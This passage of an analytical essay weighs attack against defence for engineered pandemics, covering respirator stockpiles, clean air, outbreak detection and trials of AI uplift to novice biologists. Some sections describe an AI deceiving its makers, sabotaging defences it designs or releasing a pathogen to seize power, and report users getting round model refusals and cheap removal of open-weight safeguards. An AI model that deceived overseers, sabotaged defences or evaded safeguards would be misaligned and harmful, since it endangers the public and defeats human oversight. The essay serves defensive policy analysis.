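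This advantage would shrink with time. If the cost of matching a given model fell to a third each year, a system that took $1 billion to build would cost about $4 million five years later. Dozens of companies, and some wealthy individuals, could then build one. By being careful, the first developers would delay the danger but not remove it, because a careless latecomer could eventually repeat the experiment. By then, however, defenders would have had five more years to improve their own systems.

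## Does attack have the advantage over defence?

Extra years help only if defenders gain more from them than attackers do. People who fear engineered pandemics often assume that biology is offence-dominant, meaning that harm is cheaper or faster to cause than to prevent. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) names biotechnology as a field that particularly favours attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) more cautiously cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

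### Cost, speed and the number of successes

The simplest way to compare attack and defence is by cost. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) quotes a definition from military studies in which the balance is 3 to 1 if a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbour that has spent $1 million on defence. The defender has the advantage in this example, because each dollar of defence offsets three dollars of attack. Speed can matter more than cost, since even a cheap vaccine doesn't help people who caught the disease before the vaccine was ready.

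Attackers may also need only one success, in which case the defence has to work every time. A defence that stops 99% of attacks has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. A bank could tolerate that failure rate against petty fraud, but it would be terrible if one successful attack were enough to devastate civilisation, as in Bostrom's bio-doom.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that people also use "offense-defense balance" to mean the extent of the damage, how vulnerable a target is, or how difficult an attack is. It suggests that asking which side is ahead may not be very useful, since the goal is to help defenders either way. That is sensible advice for someone choosing what to fund, but the answer matters to the case for exceptions, because restraint in advance is easier to justify where defenders can't catch up.

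Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the advantage can change hands as both sides spend more. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them separately with equal effort. If each finds 10, the defender will on average have found one of the attacker's 10, which leaves nine for the attacker to use. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine, and if each finds all 100, there are none left to use. With *N* flaws, of which each side finds *x*, the attacker can expect to have

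*x*(1 − *x*/*N*)

usable flaws. This rises until each side has found half of them, and then falls.

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line unless it is large enough. The pattern depends on the defender being able to cover every point of attack. They doubt that a warship could do this against missiles, because its interceptors would get in one another's way. If the attacker fired twice as many missiles and the ship fired twice as many interceptors, about twice as many missiles would hit the ship.

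The paper leaves attacks with pathogens to later work, but its condition is a useful test for them. Defenders probably can't prepare a vaccine for everything an attacker might release, but they may be able to block the few routes by which a pathogen enters the body.

### The attacker's choice of pathogen

Vaccines and most drugs work against particular pathogens, so defenders have to guess which ones to prepare for. An attacker can look up which diseases have a vaccine and choose something else. The attacker is therefore better placed than in the model of software flaws, where both sides search at random.

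Andrew Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity programme at the funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. In *The four pillars*, he argues that preparing for pathogens one at a time works well against natural diseases but would fail against a determined enemy. Any list of threats might have gaps, and most would probably have left out mirror bacteria. An enemy could also get round the treatment for a disease on the list. Soviet weapons scientists, for example, produced a strain of plague that resisted more than 15 antibiotics.

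Vaccines may also come too late. Even the Covid vaccines took most of a year, and some governments now want to be able to make a new one in 100 days. If cases doubled every three days and nothing slowed the spread, a single infection would become more than eight billion in those 100 days. People would change their behaviour long before then, and immunity would slow the growth, but the virus would still reach many people before the vaccine did.

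One solution is to vaccinate people before anyone knows which virus is coming. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, told Wiblin in January 2026 that several vaccines against whole families of viruses, such as all influenzas or all coronaviruses, were in phase 2 and 3 clinical trials. He suggests giving them in advance to soldiers and essential workers. If they work, an attacker would have fewer families to choose from. Having better AI tools than the attacker may not be enough to protect defenders, because finding a cure may be harder than finding a poison. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* warns that even a very good model of proteins might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model.

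### Barriers against any pathogen

Snyder-Beattie's alternative starts from the fact that a pathogen has to enter the body to cause harm, and there are only a few ways in, however many pathogens may be possible. He considers the lungs the hardest to protect, because people can sterilise water and cook food but can't stop breathing. Wealthy countries have largely controlled waterborne diseases but still have pandemics of respiratory disease.

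A barrier doesn't have to be perfect to end an outbreak. Suppose each infected person would infect *R* others, and a barrier blocks a share *b* of those infections. Each infected person then infects *R*(1 − *b*) people. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, which means that

*b* > 1 − 1/*R*.

Defenders must block 67% of transmission at *R* = 3, 83% at *R* = 6, and 93% at *R* = 15, which is about as contagious as measles. They can therefore end an outbreak with an *R* of 3 even if they fail to prevent three in ten of the infections that would otherwise occur. This is much easier than stopping every attack, although people will still die before the outbreak ends, and more will die if the barriers go up late.

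The threshold applies to the whole population, so good masks may not be enough to reach it if many people don't wear them. Suppose 60% of people wore perfect masks all the time and mixed at random with everyone else. At *R* = 3, each infected person without a mask would still infect 1.2 others without masks, and the outbreak would keep growing among them. Cleaner air that cut transmission by a quarter would reduce that number to 0.9. Vitalik Buterin describes a similar combination in *d/acc* (2025), where he imagines a 2042 pandemic that disappears in two months. Buildings in his scenario already filter their air heavily, and 60% of people wear a mask when a pocket tester detects the virus and stay at home if they are infected.

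In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin guesses how much several layers of defence could together reduce transmission. Better air might cut it by a factor of 4, instant testing by 3 and a mild boost to people's immune systems by 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and says this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. But a tenfold cut wouldn't stop measles, because epidemiologists usually put its *R* at 12 to 18, and dividing that by 10 leaves it above 1. Multiplying the factors also assumes that each layer works as well when the others are in place, but office air filters would prevent fewer infections if everyone who was infected stayed at home.

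### Respirators and clean air

The proposal with the best cost estimates is to stockpile reusable respirators, which are rubber or silicone masks with replaceable filters. *The four pillars* compares them with other equipment. A protection factor of 100 means the wearer breathes in a hundredth of the particles they would without protection.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit | Cost per person per day over six months |
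|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Under 10 | $0.05 to $0.10 | $0.05 to $0.10 |
| Disposable N95 mask | 10 to 100 | $0.50 to $1 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Reusable respirator | 100 to over 1,000 | $20 to $80 | $0.10 to $0.50 |
| Powered respirator | About 10,000 | $600 to $2,500 | $5 to $15 |

A typical reusable respirator filters out 99% of particles and costs less than $50. It lasts for six months of use without a new filter and for more than ten years in storage. If it also filters exhaled air, two people who each wear one cut the particles passing between them by a factor of up to 10,000. That is far more than the threshold requires, so filter quality is unlikely to be the main problem. People have to take their masks off to eat and sleep, and most live with someone else. Snyder-Beattie therefore assumes that they have safe places to go, and that the fear of death would make them wear their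 masks properly the rest of the time. The second assumption is reasonable for a disease that kills most people it infects, but less so for one that looks mild at first.

Only some people would need a respirator at once. Estimates of how many Americans must leave home to keep the power, water and hospitals running range from 12 million to 45 million. At $50 each, 40 million respirators would cost $2 billion. Snyder-Beattie thinks the United States could stockpile 30 million for under $500 million, but the price would have to fall from $50 to less than $17 each. Some overseas manufacturers already claim to make them for under $5.

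Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, estimate that a stockpile for the world's essential workers would cost about $50 billion over 20 years, 80,000 Hours reports. That is $2.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the United States alone is spending on biodefence in 2026.

On cost alone, the attacker still appears to have a large advantage. 80,000 Hours also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt's view that the materials and equipment to rebuild or engineer a pathogen cost less than $50,000, or a millionth of the price of the stockpile. But this leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of acquiring the skill, which is probably the harder part. One stockpile would also protect people from any number of attackers and from natural pandemics. The million-to-one ratio matters much less if the defender can buy enough protection once and afford to maintain it than if every new attack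 requires new spending.

Shortages of protective equipment forced many people to work unprotected in early 2020, and 80,000 Hours says many countries still have inadequate stockpiles. A lack of money isn't what has kept countries from stockpiling enough so far.

Treating the air in buildings works even when people forget about it. Filters are the simplest method. Another is far-UVC, a band of ultraviolet light that kills microbes but penetrates skin much less deeply than the light in older germicidal lamps. It has worked well against airborne bacteria in room-sized test chambers, but that is weaker evidence than a fall in infections, because people who work under the lamps can still catch a disease elsewhere. Balvi, a fund that Buterin helped start after an unexpected gift of cryptocurrency in 2021, has paid for research on far-UVC and for air filtering in India, Sri Lanka and the United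 States. Snyder-Beattie also wants studies of triethylene glycol, a vapour that seems to kill microbes and be safe to breathe. American factories already make enough of it each year to treat all the country's industrial floorspace.

Mirror bacteria would be much harder to keep out. If they lived in soil and dust, nobody could put a mask on the source, and a person might inhale them on an empty street. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that a protection factor of 100 would be enough outdoors. He hopes that ordinary people could use household materials and a guidebook to turn their homes into something like a hospital cleanroom within two weeks, but researchers have only begun to study this. Finland and Switzerland, whose citizens together make up about 0.2% of humanity, have shelters that could protect those citizens for as long as the food lasted.

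### Finding an outbreak early

Stockpiled masks help only if someone realises there is a pandemic. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s. To find a similarly stealthy airborne disease, public health agencies would have to look for it in people who felt healthy. Metagenomic sequencing makes this possible, even if nobody knows in advance what the pathogen is. A laboratory reads all the genetic material in a sample of sewage or a batch of nasal swabs, and software looks for sequences that are growing more common or show signs of engineering.

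Snyder-Beattie's target is to recognise any new pathogen at least a month before it has infected most of the world. He thinks an initial programme could do this for less than $100 million a year. If infections double every three days, the pathogen must be found by the time about 0.1% of people have had it, because nine more doublings, or 27 days, would bring it to half of humanity. Even a system that met the target might be too late for all of the roughly eight million people infected by then.

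By 2026 governments had started to pay for parts of this. The US federal budget for that year includes money to develop a Biothreat Radar Detection System. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on sequencing, believes the system could give the whole country reliable early warning. Britain is piloting mSCAPE, which analyses data from diagnostic laboratories. Even if both succeed, a disease could spread widely in countries that have neither.

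According to 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie's team believes its full plan would cut the risk of extinction from biological threats by at least half. He thinks equipment, safer buildings and detection could give widespread protection by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. These are the hopes of a funder that wants others to join its plan, but they show that the advantage of attack in biology may come partly from neglect of defence.

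### People who attack with AI

In computer security, attackers and defenders can often use the same AI tools. An AI that finds a flaw in a program can help a criminal exploit it or the developer fix it. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, better tools for finding flaws have the same effect as more effort on both sides. They help attackers at first, then help defenders once the tools can find most of the flaws. Defenders may do better if both sides use similar tools, because both will tend to find the same flaws. Defenders will do worse if developers introduce new flaws faster than anyone can find the old ones.

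Defenders also have an advantage in software that they lack in medicine. A developer can send a fix to every copy of a program at almost no cost, and it removes the flaw from each machine that installs it. A vaccine needs factories, refrigerators and millions of individual doses.

Many organisations don't install the repairs, though. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that arguments for an eventual defensive advantage assume that companies will invest in defence. If an attacker invests and the target doesn't, the attacker wins whatever the state of technology. A small hospital with old software and no security staff may therefore become less safe even as the best-defended companies become safer. The evidence so far doesn't show which effect will be larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that tools for finding flaws may also help attackers, and it treats how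 to steer the balance towards safety as an open question.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most security experts. In *My response to AI 2027* he predicts that developers will eventually use AI to find all the serious flaws in important software before they release it, leaving attackers none to find. He cites a fall in the number of bugs per thousand lines of well-made code, but the figures come from a survey that he had an AI research tool compile, so they are weak evidence. He expects bugs to remain where security isn't critical, and where the difficulty is working out what people want the program to do.

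Until then, defenders need a head start. Moulange wants developers to give new models to trusted defenders before the public gets them. A few months could be enough to repair a lot of software. In biology, the same few months might produce a vaccine design, but people would still have to test and manufacture it.

### A system that acts against its makers

Offence dominance poorly describes the danger from an AI system that escapes its makers' control. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the attacker and the defender as separate parties, each with its own budget. But a company that trains a more capable AI is paying for both its best defensive tool and its possible opponent. If the system is deceiving it, the company may not even know it has an opponent. It therefore makes little sense to ask what happens when both sides double their spending.

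The term makes more sense if some AI systems are trustworthy and others aren't, because people could then use the trustworthy ones to defend against the others. Buterin and his critics disagree about whether people could rely on such a defence. In one version of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, a superhuman AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that in this story the leading AI becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences hardly improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings.

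He says this holds only if the leading AI does not control the local authorities that run physical security, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they don't need defences.

Readers who replied in *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* (2025) thought Buterin had assumed too much. One pointed out that if an AI planning a takeover were also designing the defences, it could make them badly or not at all. More AI companies might not help, because they would all train their systems with similar methods and data. Kokotajlo said he would agree with Buterin about some of the defences if an aligned superintelligence were competing with the misaligned ones, but questioned whether an aligned one would exist.

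A respirator, by contrast, filters out a virus regardless of who made the virus, and its manufacturer has no reason to sabotage it. But if AI systems design and run the defences, protection against pathogens would also depend on whether people can trust those systems.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin argues for developing technology quickly but favouring the kinds that protect people over the kinds that help attackers. He calls this general policy d/acc, where the *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. His examples include vaccines, clean air, secure computer hardware and tools for detecting scams. He credits the idea of favouring defensive technology to earlier writing in effective altruism, and it closely resembles Bostrom's differential technological development.

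He disagrees with Bostrom about surveillance. He argues that if defence is easy, nobody needs a powerful central authority to hunt for attackers, and that Switzerland could keep its decentralised government partly because mountains protected it. In his 2025 essay he says he would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves.

Some technologies are hard to classify as offensive or defensive. Buterin calls nuclear weapons offensive and nuclear power neutral, but a tool for finding software flaws could help either attackers or defenders. Cleaner air is much more clearly defensive, because air filters have no obvious use in an attack.

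Defensive acceleration works less well for AI if there is little time. Buterin, its main advocate, says the most compelling objection to his essay came from people who expect superintelligence within about six years, too soon to build all these defences. He doesn't think defence alone makes AI safe, so in *d/acc* he also proposes some restraint. He would make users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm, and perhaps also the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over. If that weren't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies approve their use every week.

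For engineered pandemics, defence might be enough. If barriers kept *R* below 1 for any pathogen anyone could plausibly make, a contagious weapon would be more like anthrax. It could still kill thousands of people, but society could again learn by trial and error, and the argument for restraint in advance would be much weaker.

Defenders would have to finish this work before the attack and maintain it through decades in which nothing happened, including in countries that can't afford it now. A partial defence might discourage some attackers in the meantime. Buterin thinks that even a powerful AI might hesitate if its attack would probably fail in part, and Moulange hopes that governments could deter attackers by tracing an engineered pathogen to its source. The threat of being traced might well deter a state with cities to lose, but it would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, which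 he defines as those who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Most pathogens could therefore stop being exceptions once people have installed good barriers, but the case for restraint would hold until then. Mirror bacteria would probably remain an exception even with those barriers, because respirators and clean buildings could keep some people alive but couldn't remove the bacteria from the soil.

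## Does AI make engineered pandemics more likely?

Until most countries have barriers like these, the risk depends largely on how many people can make a contagious pathogen and how often they succeed. AI could increase both. A language model might advise people who lack training in handling viruses. A specialised biological model might help experts design a pathogen that evolution has not produced. An AI system might also choose to use a pathogen as a weapon without any human wanting it to. Most trials so far have tested advice to beginners, which may not be the most dangerous of these possibilities.

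### Advice for beginners

In the first studies, people were asked to plan an attack on paper. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) describes one from 2023 in which small groups of students with no scientific training questioned chatbots. The researchers warned that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But they had no comparison group using only the internet, so they couldn't tell how much the chatbots had added. Later studies by RAND, with 45 participants, and OpenAI, with 100, included such a group, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

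Models then improved a great deal. In spring 2025 SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true one. OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. The result surprised SecureBio's staff because the test was designed to measure hands-on knowledge. One of them, Jasper Götting, told the publication Transformer that such knowledge may only seem tacit because people need years of practice to remember so many scattered facts.

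A high score doesn't show that a beginner would benefit. Experts wrote the questions, so they had already noticed what mattered and described it in the right terms. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know what to ask, or whether to believe the answer.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The models often did better alone than the beginners did with their help, so the beginners were not using them as well as they could have. The study had only 57 participants, and it tested problems with typed answers,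 not laboratory work.

### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage carried over to a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 access to AI and the internet, and the other 76 access to only the internet. Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with safety training but no other instruction in laboratory work. The models ran without their usual biological safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

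The tasks simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but participants handled no dangerous pathogen. The three core tasks involved growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus not known to cause disease. Four participants with AI (5.2% of that group) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%).

The number of people who finished differed by one between the groups, so the trial gives no sign that AI made beginners much more likely to finish, but it doesn't rule out a large effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

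The AI group made more partial progress than the others. In the cell task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate suggests that AI probably helped a little, though it may have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success. For the three core tasks together, the model estimated that AI made success only 1.32 times as likely, whereas it would have been almost three times as likely if a gain of 1.42 on each task had multiplied across all three.

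Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think less of its help, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

The trial's organisers made the work easier than an attacker's by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the work into separate tasks. But an attacker, unlike the participants, could study at night, ask friends for help and take longer than eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

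### Why the beginners failed

Poor planning may explain part of the result, which many people took as proof that hands-on skill was the obstacle. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the participants' chat records and notebooks to re-examine the DNA task, which began with a choice that people could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, and only 12 of them finished the task. But many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), instead of 12 in 56 (21%).

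Rodriguez and colleagues blame some of these failures on the models, which often gave bad advice, especially in reply to vague questions. They found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the consequential mistakes. This is a good reason to expect a larger effect today, but it doesn't measure that effect. The 29 people who chose well may also have been more able than the rest. If so, better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests.

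Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Transformer wrote in February 2026 that the leading companies were reportedly investing in their own laboratory trials, but these are slow and expensive.

### What forecasters made of the trial

Before the trial's results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 forecasters with good records, known as superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives the median predictions for the share of beginners who would complete the core tasks.

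| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were furthest from the truth, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner.

The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the results and 0.2% afterwards. Parry and colleagues then asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial with newer models. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did.

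These answers roughly fit a simple sum in which 0.2 percentage points of the risk have nothing to do with beginners, and every 5% of beginners who succeed adds 0.1 points. That sum gives risks of 0.3%, 0.7% and 1.2%. It would mean the forecasters attributed about two-thirds of the 0.3% risk to states, professional laboratories and others who don't need a chatbot to teach them. They may have disagreed widely around these medians, so the sum is only a rough guide to what any of them believed.

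### Design tools and trained biologists

Biological design tools are AI models that learn from data about proteins and genes instead of ordinary writing. They can predict a protein's shape, propose new proteins or estimate a mutation's effects. They are hard to use without training. A writer for Transformer who has a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes, and soon could not follow the technical terms.

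Language models are starting to remove that difficulty. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* reports that AI agents can now run some design work on their own, so a wider range of people could use the tools. Agents also let experts test and refine far more designs than before.

The designs have also become more ambitious. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design whole genomes, and 16 of these became working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. These viruses don't infect people, and scientists can test them on a dish of bacteria. Someone designing a human pathogen would have no comparable way to test whether it spread between people. Peppin and colleagues noted in 2024 that even good predictions of protein structure often proved disappointing outside simulations, because the models learn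 patterns and incorporate very little physics or chemistry. Better models may have weakened that objection, but a design still has to work in a living body.

Trained people may gain more from AI than beginners do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, suggests that some university training in biology helps people ask precise questions and judge the answers. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London similarly says that AI in expert hands amplifies expertise and doesn't replace it, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which relays a Guardian report. The experts in that report consider organisations with their own laboratories and scientists the more immediate danger.

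In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of its model Claude could have supported weapons development (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). Digi24 reports that there were five cases and that some of the users got around the model's restrictions after it refused their first requests. One group was planning experiments on bird flu. Legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for natural pandemics, so a developer who sees only the conversation may be unable to tell whether the work is legitimate.

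### A pathogen as an AI's own weapon

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the AI itself decides to use biological weapons, with no human attacker involved. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has ever, on its own, started a biological weapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen. Its greater concern is that agents with broad research goals and little supervision might take dangerous steps that nobody asked for, causing something closer to a laboratory accident than a deliberate attack.

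Trials with beginners reveal little about the danger of an AI acting for itself, because such an AI would already have the knowledge and would need people only for the physical work. It might hire them without telling them the purpose, or use automated laboratories if those became good enough.

A pathogen would suit such a system in one respect, since it kills people and leaves machines intact. But an AI that still depended on people to keep it running would destroy itself by releasing one, though it might do so anyway if it misjudged how much it needed them.

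### What the developers have declared

AI companies set their own thresholds for biological danger and decide when a model has reached one. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology as a precaution. At that level, a model could meaningfully help beginners create known biological threats, but OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this. Transformer reports that in December OpenAI still described a newer model, GPT-5.2, as only "on the cusp" of this ability.

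Anthropic has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons, and in September 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the first but not the second. The distinction matters for estimates like Ord's because rebuilding a known virus could cause a global catastrophe, but a pathogen able to wipe out humanity would probably have to be new. Anthropic thinks its models still fall short of helping to create one.

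Anthropic reached the same conclusion about novel weapons for Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the company's evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Expert teams used the model on demanding research problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overstated how original its ideas were. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic has never said what score would have changed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also updated the threshold for novel weapons, so a finding in November that a model did not meet it may not mean quite the same as such a finding in the spring.

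A declaration has practical effects because companies attach safeguards to it. Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for the less restricted version.

Safeguards can fail for mundane reasons. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off for 11 months before the company disclosed the gap. Safeguards may also be weaker than their designers think. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted, despite the models' safeguards.

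Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that her team tested several open-weight models and found their abilities comparable to those of frontier models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy.

### Information is one step among many

Guerra also says that getting information from a model is one small step on a long path to an attack. Peppin and colleagues based their sceptical case on this point. They concluded in 2024 that existing studies were too speculative or too weak to support the popular fear, and they wanted researchers to examine the whole chain from intention to release. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials.

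Their verdict on the models of 2024 is weak evidence about those of 2026, but the argument about the chain doesn't depend on any particular model. How much AI's help with one step matters depends on the attacker's chances at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps and an attacker has a 10% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 1 in 100,000. If AI raises the chance at one step to 50%, the total rises to 1 in 20,000, which is five times as likely but still very unlikely. If the attacker has no chance of completing some other step, AI's help makes no difference.

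The main disagreement is whether such a step exists. Sceptics often name hands-on skill. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a poor safeguard. They write for SecureBio, which works on biological threats, but they have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Hong and colleagues' trial partly supports their argument. More than half the beginners without AI learned to keep cells alive, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But hardly anyone finished the whole sequence.

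Other sceptics think a lack of motive limits attacks. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and related sciences every year, according to Transformer, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that having the skills doesn't necessarily make anyone want to use them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks the same facts are a reason to worry. If the world has been protected because few people have both the skill and the desire to kill millions, a chatbot that supplies the skill would weaken that protection. In the formula for expected successes, *NqsT*, AI could increase the number of people with access and each attempt's chance of success, even if the share who want to attack stayed the same.

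Amodei's argument is sound if AI can supply the skill, but the trial with mid-2025 models did not show that it can. The evidence so far suggests that AI modestly increases the danger from beginners. It may increase the danger from people with training by more, but this is less certain, and hardly anyone has studied them in the laboratory.

### Help for the defenders

The same abilities are useful to people who want to stop pandemics. Hindustan Times reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab is meant to speed up the discovery of vaccines and medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. According to Homeland Security Newswire, the start-up Radical Numerics says its model can recognise both natural and engineered pathogens without an internet connection.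 Other researchers hope AI can help trace an engineered pathogen to its source, although it might also help an attacker hide that source.

Defenders face some of the same limits as attackers. A model that is better at answering questions than at guiding hands-on work does little to speed up the testing, manufacture and delivery of a vaccine. This slows defenders more, because a vaccine, unlike a weapon, has to be safe for millions of people. AI is better suited to detection, because that is mostly finding patterns in data.

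Some of the most useful measures against engineered pandemics hardly involve AI. In February 2026, Transformer found that no rule required American companies to check orders for synthetic DNA against lists of dangerous sequences. By November, the United States had imposed new rules on such orders, which biosecurity experts praised with reservations, according to Homeland Security Newswire. These checks work whether an attacker got advice from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague.

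### Joint policy and double counting

If AI makes engineered pandemics more likely, governments have good reason to plan for the two together. They might restrict what public models reveal about pathogens, let approved scientists use less restricted versions, and fund people who understand both fields. These policies would make sense even if AI and pathogens were not alike. Governments make joint rules about alcohol and cars because drinking causes crashes, not because the two are similar. Even a trial in which AI turned every beginner into a virologist would not show whether an AI can copy itself or whether people could take back control from one.

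The causal link also makes tables of risks harder to read. If a person uses a chatbot's advice to start a pandemic, it belongs most naturally under engineered pandemics. If an AI releases a virus to seize power, the event could be listed under either AI or engineered pandemics. Parry and colleagues asked about "human-caused" outbreaks, including accidents. That phrase covers a person who takes advice from a chatbot, but it is unclear whether it covers an AI that acts alone.

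Ord puts the existential risk from unaligned AI at 10% and from engineered pandemics at 3.3%. The combined risk would be 13.3% if no catastrophe counted as both, and 10% if every existential pandemic were also an AI catastrophe. Double counting could therefore inflate the combined risk by at most 3.3 percentage points, which is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

The choice of heading could make a bigger difference to how the two risks compare. Suppose that 2 of Ord's 10 percentage points for AI come from futures in which an AI uses a pathogen, and that he counted these only under AI. Counting them under engineered pandemics instead would lower AI to 8% and raise engineered pandemics to 5.3%. AI would then be 1.5 times as likely as an engineered pandemic to cause an existential catastrophe, instead of three times, even though the actual dangers would be the same. Someone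 dividing money between the two fields would learn more by asking what each remedy prevents, since some remedies, such as respirators, reduce both risks.

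## Do the four features single out these two technologies?

AI could make engineered pandemics more likely without resembling them. Anyone who claims the two are alike, and unlike most other technologies, has to compare them with other dangerous inventions. A principled list of exceptions would include every technology with the four features and no others.

The table lists scores for eight risks, with separate rows for misuse of AI and loss of control over AI. Molecular nanotechnology would use tiny machines to build objects molecule by molecule. Nobody has made it work, so it is scored on the assumption that somebody could. A gene drive is an engineered gene that a carrier passes to nearly all its offspring instead of the usual half. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by putting reflective particles in the upper atmosphere.

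| Risk | Self-replication | Cheap access | Offence dominance | Irreversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | Yes: a contagious one keeps spreading after its author stops | Partly: DNA is cheap, but laboratory skill is scarce | Yes, for now: vaccines take months and few buildings have good barriers | Partly: a worldwide disease is hard to eradicate, but societies have recovered from pandemics |
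| AI misuse | No: people do the copying | Yes: capable models cost little to use | Partly: defenders do better in software than in biology | Partly: nobody can recall published weights, but companies can withdraw hosted models |
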